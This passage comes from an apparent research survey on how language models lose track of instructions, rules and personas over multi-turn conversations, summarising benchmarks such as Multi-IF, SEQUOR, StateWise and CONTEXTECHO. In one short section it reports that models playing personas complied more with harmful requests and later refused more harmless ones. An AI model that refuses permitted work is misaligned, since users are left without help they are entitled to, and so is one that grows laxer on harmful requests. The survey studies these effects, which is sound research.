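The real results looked more like the bottom row. Average aptitude fell from about 76 in the full version to 65 in the split version, while unreliability rose from about 24 to 50. Laban and colleagues concluded that models do worse in conversation mainly because they become less reliable, and that they keep most of their ability.

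That conclusion depends partly on how these measures work. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail. On these tasks, a model has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 whether it succeeds in two runs out of ten or in eight, so a drop from eight successes to two would change neither number. High aptitude therefore shows that the model can still succeed on these tasks, but not that its ability is intact.

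Lowering the temperature to reduce randomness didn't solve the problem. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 with the full instruction but about 30 in split conversations, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0. Language models can still give different replies to the same input at this setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

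### Early answers and repeated instructions

Models often answer before they have enough information. On the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first gave a complete answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since some problems may be harder and also more likely to prompt early answers. But the answers also grew longer with each attempt, as one would expect if models were patching old drafts instead of starting again.

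Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the model what the user had said. In one, every message repeated all the earlier pieces. In the other, the conversation ran as usual, and then a final message said that the earlier answers were wrong and listed all the pieces again. These are the average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks:

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
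| All pieces at once | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Every message repeats earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Final message repeats all pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final reminder recovers about half of the loss, and repeating the pieces in every message recovers less. In the bottom row, GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower than with the single list alone, even though the last message also contains the whole task. Forgetting what the user said can't explain this gap, so something in the earlier conversation must be lowering the score.

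The study's most direct test of in-context alignment was a system prompt warning the model that the conversation would probably have several turns and leave out details at first. The prompt improved scores by only about 1%.

In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, splitting each instruction into just two messages was enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini do much worse. These instructions were unusually complex, so splitting simpler ones in two might hurt performance less.

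### TurnWise and self-contained requests

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) instead ends each conversation with an ordinary AlpacaEval request that makes sense by itself. Up to seven turns on related topics come before it. A language model wrote the user's messages in those turns, and GPT-4 wrote the replies. In one example, the user asks about famous game-winning plays in sport and then asks the model to describe a winning play as a commentator would. The earlier turns may suggest ideas, but the model doesn't need them to answer.

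GPT-4.1, the judge, compares the model's reply with two others. The first is GPT-4's reply to the final request alone, which gives a win rate that can be compared with the model's ordinary AlpacaEval score. The second is the same model's reply to the final request alone. In this second comparison, a win rate below 50% means that the model did worse after the earlier turns.

| Model | Request alone, against GPT-4 | After earlier turns, against GPT-4 | After earlier turns, against itself |
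|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5% | 83.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7% | 48.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 18.7% | 40.2% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3 8B are nearly unaffected, while GPT-5 Chat loses five points against GPT-4. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of about one point means little. Across all ten models, results against GPT-4 range from a loss of 7.7 points to a gain of 2.4.

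The two comparisons don't always agree. Llama 3.1 8B does slightly better against GPT-4 after the earlier turns, but its replies then lose to its own single-turn replies about 60% of the time. Length may explain the difference, since the comparison with GPT-4 corrects for it and the comparison with the model's own replies is a plain win rate. If earlier turns lead a model to write shorter answers, a judge biased toward long answers would prefer the single-turn replies. Graf and colleagues didn't test this.

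They tested whether training could help, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Ai2's Olmo 3 that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The model initially won 23.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 when given the request alone and 10.0% when the request followed earlier turns. Further fine-tuning on 10,000 artificial multi-turn conversations raised these figures to 25.1% and 24.1%, nearly closing the gap between the two conditions. Its win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 30.1% to 42.9%.

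The same training lowered its IFEval score from 81.3 to 76.7 and also lowered its score on a knowledge test. Adding the conversations at a later stage, when the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, helped less but lowered the IFEval score by only about one point.

Most of the improvement in win rate against the model's own replies came from extra chat data of any kind, rather than from practice with several turns. In another run with a slightly different set of 10,000 conversations, the researchers cut each conversation down to its first turn. The win rate still rose to 40.2%, compared with 41.9% for the uncut conversations. Closing the gap in the comparison with GPT-4 did depend on multi-turn data, but two-turn conversations were enough.

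### Why one study finds a large loss and the other a small one

The two studies use different scales, so a 39% loss in task scores can't be compared directly with a loss of a few points in win rate. Even so, two features of the designs give reason to expect a larger loss in Laban's test.

In a split conversation, the task is spread across several user messages, so the model has to combine them and often has to change an answer when a new detail arrives. In TurnWise, by contrast, a model could ignore everything before the last message and still do well.

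The experiments also differ in whose replies make up the history. In Laban's, models continue from their own replies (own history), so if a model wrongly answers three hours to the snowball problem, that answer is still in the conversation when the user mentions the melting. In Graf's, all models continue from the same GPT-4 replies (fixed history), so their own mistakes don't carry over. When Graf and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 replies with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores for the Olmo models changed by two points or less. That is reassuring about the benchmark, but an irrelevant weak reply is much easier to ignore than a wrong attempt at the same problem.

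A translation experiment by Laban and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. At each turn, the user supplied two more sentences of a German document and asked for a translation of everything so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had their own earlier translations in context, and their performance didn't drop, so several turns of a model's own text aren't harmful in themselves. New sentences add to a translation without changing what is already there. Performance seems to drop when new information requires a model to revise its answer.

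Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested more directly how a model's own earlier replies affect its performance. They took finished split conversations with five models, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write the last reply again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the task.

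The average change was small, but some tasks had large gains and others large losses. Scores rose by 22.3 points on calls to software tools and fell by 13.3 on code, where an earlier draft may be useful even if it contains mistakes. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned about half of the failed conversations into successes and about 15% of the successful ones into failures. Padding the replacement text to the original length made almost no difference, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the text.

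This experiment may underestimate the harm from a model's own replies. The simulated user wrote its messages in response to those replies, and a message like "Yes, in that order" makes little sense without the question it answers. Even allowing for this, the result doesn't support attributing the whole loss to models repeating their own mistakes.

Deleting a model's replies also works only on some tasks. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), removing all assistant messages worked well on Laban's split instructions, but it reduced every model's score to 0% on tau2-bench, which tests tool use over many turns, because the deleted messages contained the tool results. The paper explains the difference by distinguishing self-contained turns, where the user's messages are enough, from turns that refer back to the assistant's work.

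The same researchers had a second model, GPT-5-mini, read each conversation and write down what the user wanted. On maths and code, results were worse than without this help when the second model could see the assistant's replies. Telling it to rely only on the user's stated requirements didn't close the gap. Here too, removing the text from the context worked much better than telling the model to disregard it.

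### Newer models

Later models still lose accuracy when instructions are split across turns, though less than earlier models did. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a repeat of the test by Laban's team in early 2026. The average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python code.

In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025, because Li and colleagues scored the last answer instead of the best one and ran everything at temperature 0. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in Laban's experiment, and the model hadn't become more robust between the two experiments. In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model, lost about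 six points less than GPT-4o, a modest improvement.

The loss also depends on the task. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 factual questions that each require several steps, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. Ten models lost 17% on average when they answered from memory, and 11.7% when they had a search system that used all the user's messages so far.

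Rewording caused more of the loss here. Even with all the clues in one message, the largest models lost 5.7% when answering from memory, and some search systems found worse documents because the clues no longer resembled the original question. If only the full and split versions had been compared, all of these losses would have been wrongly attributed to the conversation.

Training can remove much of the loss, which suggests that the loss isn't a fixed limit of these models. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for correct answers and also for declining to answer while information was missing. Performance on split instructions rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of correctly declining rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models trained on their own outputs closed 75% to 100% of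 the gap on split maths problems.

### How far split instructions resemble real conversations

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) criticise the split-instruction design as too narrow because every conversation reveals one task piece by piece, whereas real users change the subject, ask separate questions and comment on earlier answers. In the real conversations they examined, 36.4% of user messages after the first needed no earlier context. Those messages look more like the turns in TurnWise than those in the snowball problem.

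Their evidence also suggests that the underlying problem occurs outside artificial tests. A language model reviewed 729 GPT-5.2 replies from real conversations and flagged about 14% for carrying over something unhelpful from earlier replies. In one case, a user switched to a different method of plotting data, and GPT-5.2 kept a setting from the old method. The 14% includes both small slips and serious errors, so it doesn't show how often users ended up with a wrong answer.

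Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of natural dialogue. They expect models to do worse in real conversations, because their simulated user never changes its mind and always supplies everything the model needs. But many real conversations are easier in another way, since a later message often contains a complete request. We can't tell from the 39% alone which effect is larger. The pieces are also details of a single task, not standing rules such as a word limit on every reply, so a model could do well on this test and still forget such a rule.

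## Scripted conversations in which rules accumulate, change or are withdrawn

A standing rule applies until the user changes or withdraws it. To test whether models follow such rules, researchers script conversations in which the user sets a rule, moves on to other requests, and may also add, replace or withdraw rules. They then check the model's replies against the rules in force at the time. The models tested are again all fine-tuned.

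### Multi-IF and EvolIF

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval's programmatic checkers to three-turn conversations. Each turn adds rules and the earlier ones stay in force, so a user who bans commas in the first message expects none in the third reply. The benchmark has 4,501 conversations in eight languages. It excludes rules that would conflict with earlier ones, so the user never withdraws a rule.

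All 14 models did worse with each turn. OpenAI's o1-preview, which tied for the best third-turn score, fell from 87.7% on the first turn to 70.7% on the third.

Part of that fall comes from how the score is calculated. It averages the share of individual rules met with the share of conversations in which the reply meets every rule, and the second share drops as rules accumulate even if the model forgets nothing. If o1-preview met each turn's rules 87.7% of the time, independently, it would meet all three turns' rules together about 67% of the time, while the share of individual rules met would stay at 87.7%. The average of the two would be about 78%. On this crude estimate, the added rules alone explain more than half of the 17-point fall, and the rest comes from something else, such as forgetting.

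He and colleagues did find forgetting, with models often breaking a rule they had followed one turn earlier. This happened more between the first and second turns than between the second and third. Models also sometimes resumed following a rule they had broken. The two o1 models, which reason before answering, did this for about a quarter of their broken rules, a higher share than the other models.

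Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, let the rules change and let conversations run longer. In their benchmark, EvolIF, the user can continue a topic, start a new one or return to an old one, and can add, change or remove rules each time. There are 12 groups of rules, covering things like length, letter case and emotional tone. A conversation ends when the model fails three turns in a row, which stands for a user losing patience. (The formula printed in the paper has success and failure the wrong way round.)

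| Model | Turns before the end | Turns with every rule met | Success rate right after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 27.5% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 19.1% |

These are averages over 150 conversations. Jia and colleagues also report a "robustness" of 66.4% for GPT-5, which is the average share of successful turns in a conversation. Robustness can't reach 100% because every conversation ends with three failures. The maximum for a 19-turn conversation is 84%.

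The failures come in clusters. GPT-5 met every rule on 73% of its turns, and if its failures had fallen at random, three in a row would have taken about 68 turns on average. Failures probably cluster because a rule the model can't follow usually stays in force on the next turn. GPT-5 had the most difficulty with rules about letter case.

Many conversations end around turns 4 and 11, which Jia and colleagues interpret as a shared limit on the complexity models can track. The earlier drop has a simpler explanation, since three failures can end a conversation and turn 3 is the earliest this can happen.

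### SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations

Rules like "use this keyword exactly four times" are easy to check but rare in real life. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from rules that people had given to chatbots. A language model extracted them from a public collection of a million conversations, and three LLM judges filtered the results.

A rule first had to apply widely, so every judge had to find it suitable for at least 70% of 100 sample requests. This excludes a demand for a Python function. The rule also had to be hard to meet by accident. Small models answered 100 requests without seeing it, and every judge had to find that at least 70% of the answers broke it, which excludes "Answer in proper English." Finally, the judges had to agree at least 70% of the time on whether a reply met the rule, which excludes requests such as "Write a creative response." The 1,446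 rules that passed include a ban on pronouns and a request for grammar mistakes.

Each conversation has 50 questions and is built around one of 200 invented people. The questions stay the same while the rules arrive in five ways, two of which run at two speeds, making seven versions and 1,400 conversations. Each model continues from its own replies, and an LLM judge checks every reply against all the rules in force. Canaverde and colleagues tested ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the fiftieth.

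| How the rules arrive | Average fall | Fall for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule, then another every 5 or 10 turns, up to three | 63% | 40% |
| One rule, replaced every 5 or 10 turns | not stated | up to 12% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The paper's abstract reports falls of over 11%, 40% and 9%, which match the best model's results, without identifying them as such. The introduction puts the average fall for three rules at once (38%) beside the best model's fall for rules added over time (40%), which makes the two conditions look almost equally hard. The average fall for rules added over time was 63%.

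Canaverde and colleagues don't say whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the starting score. Their chart plots the change in accuracy, which suggests points. The difference matters most for the larger falls. A model that starts at 90% ends at 50% if it loses 40 points, but at 54% if it loses 40% of its score. Gemini's final accuracy of below 60% with three rules is consistent with either reading.

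The 63% is also hard to interpret because those conversations start with one rule and end with three, so it combines the effects of time and extra rules. It is fairer to compare conversations once both have three rules. When the third rule was added, at turn 11 or turn 21 depending on how quickly rules were introduced, accuracy fell below that of conversations with three rules from the start. Rules added one by one therefore seem harder to keep than the same number given together.

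Each time the user replaced the rule with a new one, average accuracy rose back to about its first-turn level, even after 40 turns. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop a model from following a new instruction. Accuracy then fell again over the following turns, often faster than it had the first time.

When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the program cut the oldest text, which might include a rule from the first message. This can't explain why average accuracy fell by 27% with random additions and replacements, because the user had stated every rule in force within the previous 15 turns.

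### The age of a rule and the number of rules

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that how early a rule was given had no effect on whether models followed it. The test spreads one to three of IFBench's difficult format rules across conversations of four to ten user messages and scores only the last reply. Models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules given just before the final reply, and they did no worse in longer conversations than in shorter ones.

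Averaged over 14 models, the share of tasks in which the final reply met every rule fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 48.4% over all these tasks. The share of individual rules met stayed between 33% and 40% however many there were, so each rule was about as hard to meet, but with more rules the models had more chances to miss one.

The decline is smaller than it would be if the model met each rule independently. In that case, a model with a 33.4% chance of meeting each rule would meet three together only 3.7% of the time. Task selection may be part of the reason. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied every rule in at least one of eight attempts, which removes the worst combinations. This may also remove conversations in which models are unusually likely to stop following an early rule, and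 so hide some of the effect of a rule's age.

Xu and colleagues suggest that their result differs from SEQUOR's because SEQUOR's conversations are much longer. Length can't fully explain the difference, because accuracy in SEQUOR already dropped noticeably in the five or ten turns between replacements.

The source of the replies in the history may matter more. ComplexIF uses a fixed history from the strong models that helped build the benchmark, whereas in SEQUOR the history contains the model's own replies, and it may copy its earlier mistakes. Many of ComplexIF's rules are also so hard that models fail them even when the rules are new, which leaves less room for a decline. Running SEQUOR with a fixed history of replies that follow the rules would show how much of the decline comes from copying, but nobody seems to have done this.

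### How StateWise scores withdrawn rules

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) wrote conversations of four to eight turns in which the user can add, amend or revoke a rule. Half the conversations also include an unrelated request before the user comes back to the task. Programmatic checkers score every reply.

After each user message, the script has two sets of rules. A holds the rules in force, at most three at a time. R holds the rules the user has revoked and the old versions of amended ones. If the user restores a revoked rule, it moves back to A. The script makes every change itself, so the correct sets are always known without human labels.

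Let s(r, c) be 1 if reply r meets rule c and 0 if it doesn't. The two scores for a turn are

$$\text{persistence}_t = \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{c \in A_t} s(r_t, c) \qquad\quad \text{relapse}_t = \frac{1}{|R'_t|}\sum_{c \in R'_t} s(r_t, c)$$

R′ is R without two kinds of rule that would make the relapse score meaningless. The first is any rule that ordinary replies meet more than 10% of the time. For example, almost 95% of the model's normal replies avoid a given forbidden word, so avoiding it after the ban has ended isn't evidence that the model is still following the ban. The second is the old version of a changed rule, when any reply that follows the new version also follows the old one. A conversation succeeds only if persistence is 1 and relapse is 0 at every turn.

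Suppose a user wants short texts for a museum leaflet. The first message asks for at most 80 words and exactly three bullets.

| Turn | Change by the user | Rules in force | Withdrawn rules that count | The model's reply | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds both rules | 80 words, three bullets | none | 62 words, three bullets | 2/2 | – |
| 2 | cuts the limit to 40 words | 40 words, three bullets | none | 55 words, three bullets | 1/2 | – |
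| 3 | drops the bullets, adds the ending "Enjoy your visit!" | 40 words, ending | three bullets | 35 words, three bullets, correct ending | 2/2 | 1/1 |
| 4 | changes the ending to "See you soon!" | 40 words, new ending | three bullets, old ending | 38 words, three bullets, new ending | 2/2 | 1/2 |

At turn 2 the 80-word limit moves into R but doesn't count, because any reply within 40 words is also within 80. At turn 3 the reply obeys every rule in force but still has the bullets the user has just dropped. Averaged over the turns where each score applies, persistence is 0.875 and relapse is 0.75, and the conversation fails. If the second reply had been 15 words shorter, persistence would have been perfect at every turn, even though the model never stopped using bullets.

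### Writing the rules down and obeying them

Varshney and Yadav first tested the released fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B on 240 conversations. Persistence fell from 0.887 on the first turn to 0.653 on the eighth. Persistence measures the share of rules in force that the model follows, so it doesn't fall simply because there are more rules to satisfy, as an all-or-nothing score would. Relapse stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 after the first change, with no trend. Only 27.5% of conversations were successful.

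Having the model write down the current rules before each answer made its results worse. Persistence fell from 0.793 to 0.587, relapse rose from 0.109 to 0.162, and successes dropped to 8.8%. The model's lists were nearly always wrong. It left rules out, invented rules from the content of the task, and never recorded any as revoked. The prompt demanded a strict data format that the model had no practice with, so a reminder in ordinary sentences might do less harm.

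The researchers then trained the model to keep the list. They first taught it to summarise a conversation as rules in force and rules revoked, and to answer with that summary in view. They then trained it on its own outputs, using only turns where the list was exactly right and the reply followed every rule in force and no revoked ones. On the kinds of rule used in training, the model now wrote a perfect list on 92% of turns, but it obeyed revoked rules more than twice as often as before.

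The table gives results on 300 other conversations, where a third of the kinds of rule were new to the trained models.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.799 | 0.130 |
| As released, with a correct list of the rules in force in each message | 0.877 | 0.148 |
| The same, also listing revoked rules under "do not follow" | 0.871 | 0.380 |
| Trained on single messages with rules | 0.847 | 0.164 |
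| Trained to track the rules | 0.853 | 0.246 |
| Tracking, then taught to prefer replies that meet rules in force | 0.881 | 0.284 |
| Tracking, then taught mainly to prefer replies that drop revoked rules | 0.834 | 0.094 |

Training on examples of rule-following made the model follow rules more often in general, including rules that no longer applied. Varshney and Yadav had removed every relapse into a revoked rule from the training examples, but leaving out an error doesn't by itself teach a model to avoid it. The last version was trained on pairs of its own replies, in most of which the worse reply followed a revoked rule and the better one didn't. This brought relapse below the released model's level and raised the success rate from 29.0% to 37.0%.

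The released Qwen2.5-7B already relapsed more, at 0.230. Training it to track the rules left relapse almost unchanged (0.220), and the final stage cut it to 0.144. Of the two models, relapse doubled only on Llama, but learning to track the rules did little to stop relapse on either.

### What a test rewards when nothing is withdrawn

Multi-IF does not test whether a model stops following a withdrawn rule, because its users never withdraw one. EvolIF's users do, but only the rules still in force are scored, so a model that keeps avoiding commas after the user has lifted the ban loses no points. Keeping an old rule lowers the score only if a replacement contradicts it, as when the user switches from capitals to lowercase. SEQUOR has the same gap, since its replacement conversations show that models adopt the new rule but not whether they drop the old one.

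Measuring relapse as well as persistence can change which model looks best. In conversations with familiar kinds of rules, the Llama version trained to prefer replies that follow the rules in force reached a persistence of 0.979, against 0.904 for the version also trained to drop revoked rules. The first version looks better on persistence alone, but its relapse was 0.308, compared with 0.042 for the second.

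Multi-IF also ranks the models in the wrong order for a user who changes their mind. On its third turn, the version that relapsed least met every rule in 33.6% of conversations, compared with 40.0% for the released Llama. Only part of this gap comes from Multi-IF rewarding models that keep following earlier rules. The same training lowered the single-turn IFEval score from 72.5% to 66.0%, so the model had also become worse at kinds of rule it hadn't practised.

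Scoring relapse alone would be no better, because a model that ignores every rule never relapses. A useful test must also score whether the model follows rules while they are in force, and it must withdraw rules whose continued effect would be visible in the model's responses.

### How far the results from small models extend

The Llama and Qwen models in StateWise are small and date from 2024. Varshney and Yadav warn that stronger models may rarely relapse, and the evidence on simple rules supports this.

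Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, gave models a programming task along with demands for extra, empty functions, then withdrew one of the demands after some unrelated messages. Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function 1.1% of the time when the conversation contained two such demands, and 40.3% of the time when it contained eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, didn't relapse, though zero relapses in 67 conversations, the number of tasks, would still allow a true rate of up to about 4.5%. The models wrote code only once, at the end, so Qwen3-8B wasn't copying its own earlier answers. A relapse doesn't always mean that the model missed the withdrawal, since the withdrawn function occasionally appeared beneath a comment saying it had been removed.

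Zhu also found that a one-sentence note about the withdrawal reduced relapse. Llama, however, relapsed almost three times as often when every message listed its revoked rules under "do not follow". The tasks and wording differ too much to say which result is typical. A developer reminding a small model of its rules would be safer listing only those in force.

Stronger models still have trouble when a user considers changing the task. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts 414 of the split tasks from Laban's experiment. In one, the user is buying four bags of something, suggests buying two instead, and then either confirms or drops the change. Another version replaces the suggestion with two harmless clarifications. Averaged over eight models, accuracy was 55.4% with no interruption, 51.0% with the clarifications, 49.9% when the user accepted the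 change and 47.4% when the user rejected it. A rejected change leaves the task as it was, so the model should ignore it.

Across all tasks, Qwen3-8B lost 18.6 points after a rejected change, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 2.9. Sonnet lost more, 7.0 points, after the clarifications that changed nothing, so its 2.9-point loss may have little to do with the rejected change. On programming tasks, Luna scored at least 85% in every version.

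Larger models also break rules they can restate. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), seven models drafted research plans under five to eight fixed requirements while the user kept asking for something more novel or for one more component. The models could restate the requirements almost perfectly when asked separately, but their final plans departed from at least one requirement in 7.9% of runs for GPT-5.4, 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, as judged by Claude Opus 4.6.

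Those rates depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.4 judged the same plans, its own rate was 42.1% and Gemini's was 80.3%. Most of the departures Opus found were mild, stretching a requirement rather than plainly breaking it. A user who asks for one more component also pushes against the original limits, so some of these models may have been prioritizing the latest request.

Accumulated rules are the clearest remaining problem in large models. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more than half of ComplexIF's format tasks. Reasoning helps, and switching it on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. But Xu and colleagues found that most models kept only about a third of their one-rule success rate when given three rules, whether they started at 16% or 41%. The two Gemini models kept about half. The kind of rule also matters, since the same 14 models met 90.6% of requirements about matters such as persona,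 tone and scope. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The trend from small to large models suggests that those would relapse less on simple withdrawn rules, but it gives less reason to expect that they can satisfy many exact rules at once.

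## Measurements of how system prompts and assigned personas fade

Suppose a tutoring service's system prompt tells the model to ask questions and never give the answer outright. The student can't see this rule and won't repeat it, so the model has to keep following it without reminders. To measure how long a system prompt or persona (a character for the model to play) keeps its effect, researchers set one, let a conversation run, and ask the model test questions at fixed points. They call a drop in the score "drift". All the models in these studies are fine-tuned.

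A test question can affect the rest of the conversation. Most of these researchers therefore copy the conversation up to a given turn, such as the sixth, add the question to the copy, score the reply and discard the copy.

### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) report an early measurement in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. (This is a different Li from the one in the split-instructions study.) They had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. The tested copy might be told "Always reply in French" and its partner told to be joyful. At each round, they replaced the partner's message with a probe such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and a short program estimated the probability that the reply was in French. They wrote 100 system prompts of this kind and averaged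 the results over 200 random pairs.

The chat version of Llama-2-70B followed its system prompt less and less over the eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 also drifted. The Llama model began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen, apparently by imitating the partner's messages. It still drifted when the partner had no system prompt, so a competing instruction can't be the whole cause. Both models date from 2023, so their rate of drift is weak evidence of how fast current models drift.

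Li and colleagues suspected the attention mechanism. When a language model writes token t, it gives each earlier token i a weight α, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to a system prompt of length |s| is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

If the model spread its attention evenly, this share would be |s|/t and shrink a little with every token. In Llama-2-7B, it stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. The paper's explanation, worked out for a simplified model, is that a model's own words stay close to what the context already contains, while a user can introduce anything.

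Attention to the system prompt and compliance with it fell together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other, and the researchers call the link a hypothesis. When they artificially raised attention to the prompt, they got a better balance between compliance and general performance than when they repeated the prompt before every user message. So attention to the prompt can affect compliance, but something else could still have caused the original drift.

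### SysBench and its falling scores

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on 500 system prompts adapted from real ones, each with five user messages. The messages build on each other in 356 of the conversations and are independent in the other 144. GPT-4o checked every reply against a hand-written list of the applicable constraints, and agreed with people more than 94% of the time.

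GPT-4o was also the best of the models tested. It met 87.1% of constraints and gave a fully compliant reply 76.4% of the time, but scored only 54.4% on "session stability", which is the number of turns before a model's first mistake divided by five. An early mistake therefore lowers the score sharply. The share of conversations without a mistake also falls from turn to turn, even if the model never drifts. In independent conversations, GPT-4o complied fully on the first turn 77.8% of the time. At that rate, it would complete all five turns without a mistake in 28% of conversations, and it did so in 26.4%.

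Dividing each turn's figure by the previous one removes this effect. The result is the success rate at each turn among conversations with no mistake so far:

| Model and type of conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, independent messages | 78% | 78% | 77% | 72% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, linked messages | 85% | 81% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, linked messages | 79% | 74% | 72% | 66% | 59% |

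GPT-4o shows no clear drift with independent messages and a small early drop with linked ones, while Qwen2.5-72B gets worse at every turn. Harder messages late in the conversation can't fully explain Qwen's decline, because GPT-4o received the same ones. The later columns contain only conversations that had gone well, which may be easier, so the real decline could be somewhat larger.

Qin and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier replies with correct ones. Compliance improved in linked conversations, but in independent ones the change was no larger than chance variation. Some of the apparent fading of the system prompt therefore comes from the model's own earlier mistakes. In the three open models they examined, attention to the system prompt also fell over the five turns, and it fell more steeply in linked conversations. This fits the attention hypothesis but is again only a correlation.

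### Characters over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) assigned eight fictional characters, among them HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, to seven models. The models ranged in size from 4 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose parameter count Google doesn't disclose. Each dialogue ran for more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points and asked the same sets of test questions at each point.

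They also ran everything without a persona. This control shows how the model behaves when it has no guidance that could fade.

A judge model rated how well the replies matched the character's knowledge and style, and whether they stayed in character. All three ratings fell, and they fell further when the user made ordinary requests. The models' answers to a Big Five personality questionnaire moved away from the character's profile and towards the answers the same models gave with no persona. The researchers also counted word patterns that distinguished persona replies from ordinary ones, and found 41% fewer at the end than at the start. Every dialogue fit within the model's context window, so the models could read the persona description throughout. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted measurably.

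At the start, models playing a character were more willing to answer harmful requests than the same models without one, and this difference shrank as the persona faded. But in the interview dialogues, the models also began to refuse more harmless requests, so not every change was a return to their behavior without a persona.

Current models still drift from their assigned personas. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations with 14 replies each. Four judge models without access to the persona rated each stretch of conversation on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire.

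Repeating the full persona description reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Intervening only after drift appeared worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule. Having another model write an instruction about the specific behaviours that had gone missing reduced drift by 87%, but that model could see the judges' ratings for each symptom, so its instructions were partly tailored to the test. None of the methods stopped drift completely.

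### Long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether assistants keep the reserved manner that developers train into them, which is not written in the prompt. A model asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat will often reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it may answer "Python".

The main experiment used a real session with Claude Code, a programming agent, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The researchers took text from 12 points in the session, placed it before five questions of this sort, and tested 23 models on them. As a control, they used meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. A judge scored each reply from 0 (a committed personal answer) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

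The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Models from the same company could differ widely, with a gap of 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1. The gap for GPT-5 was 0.28. Newer models vary just as much. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

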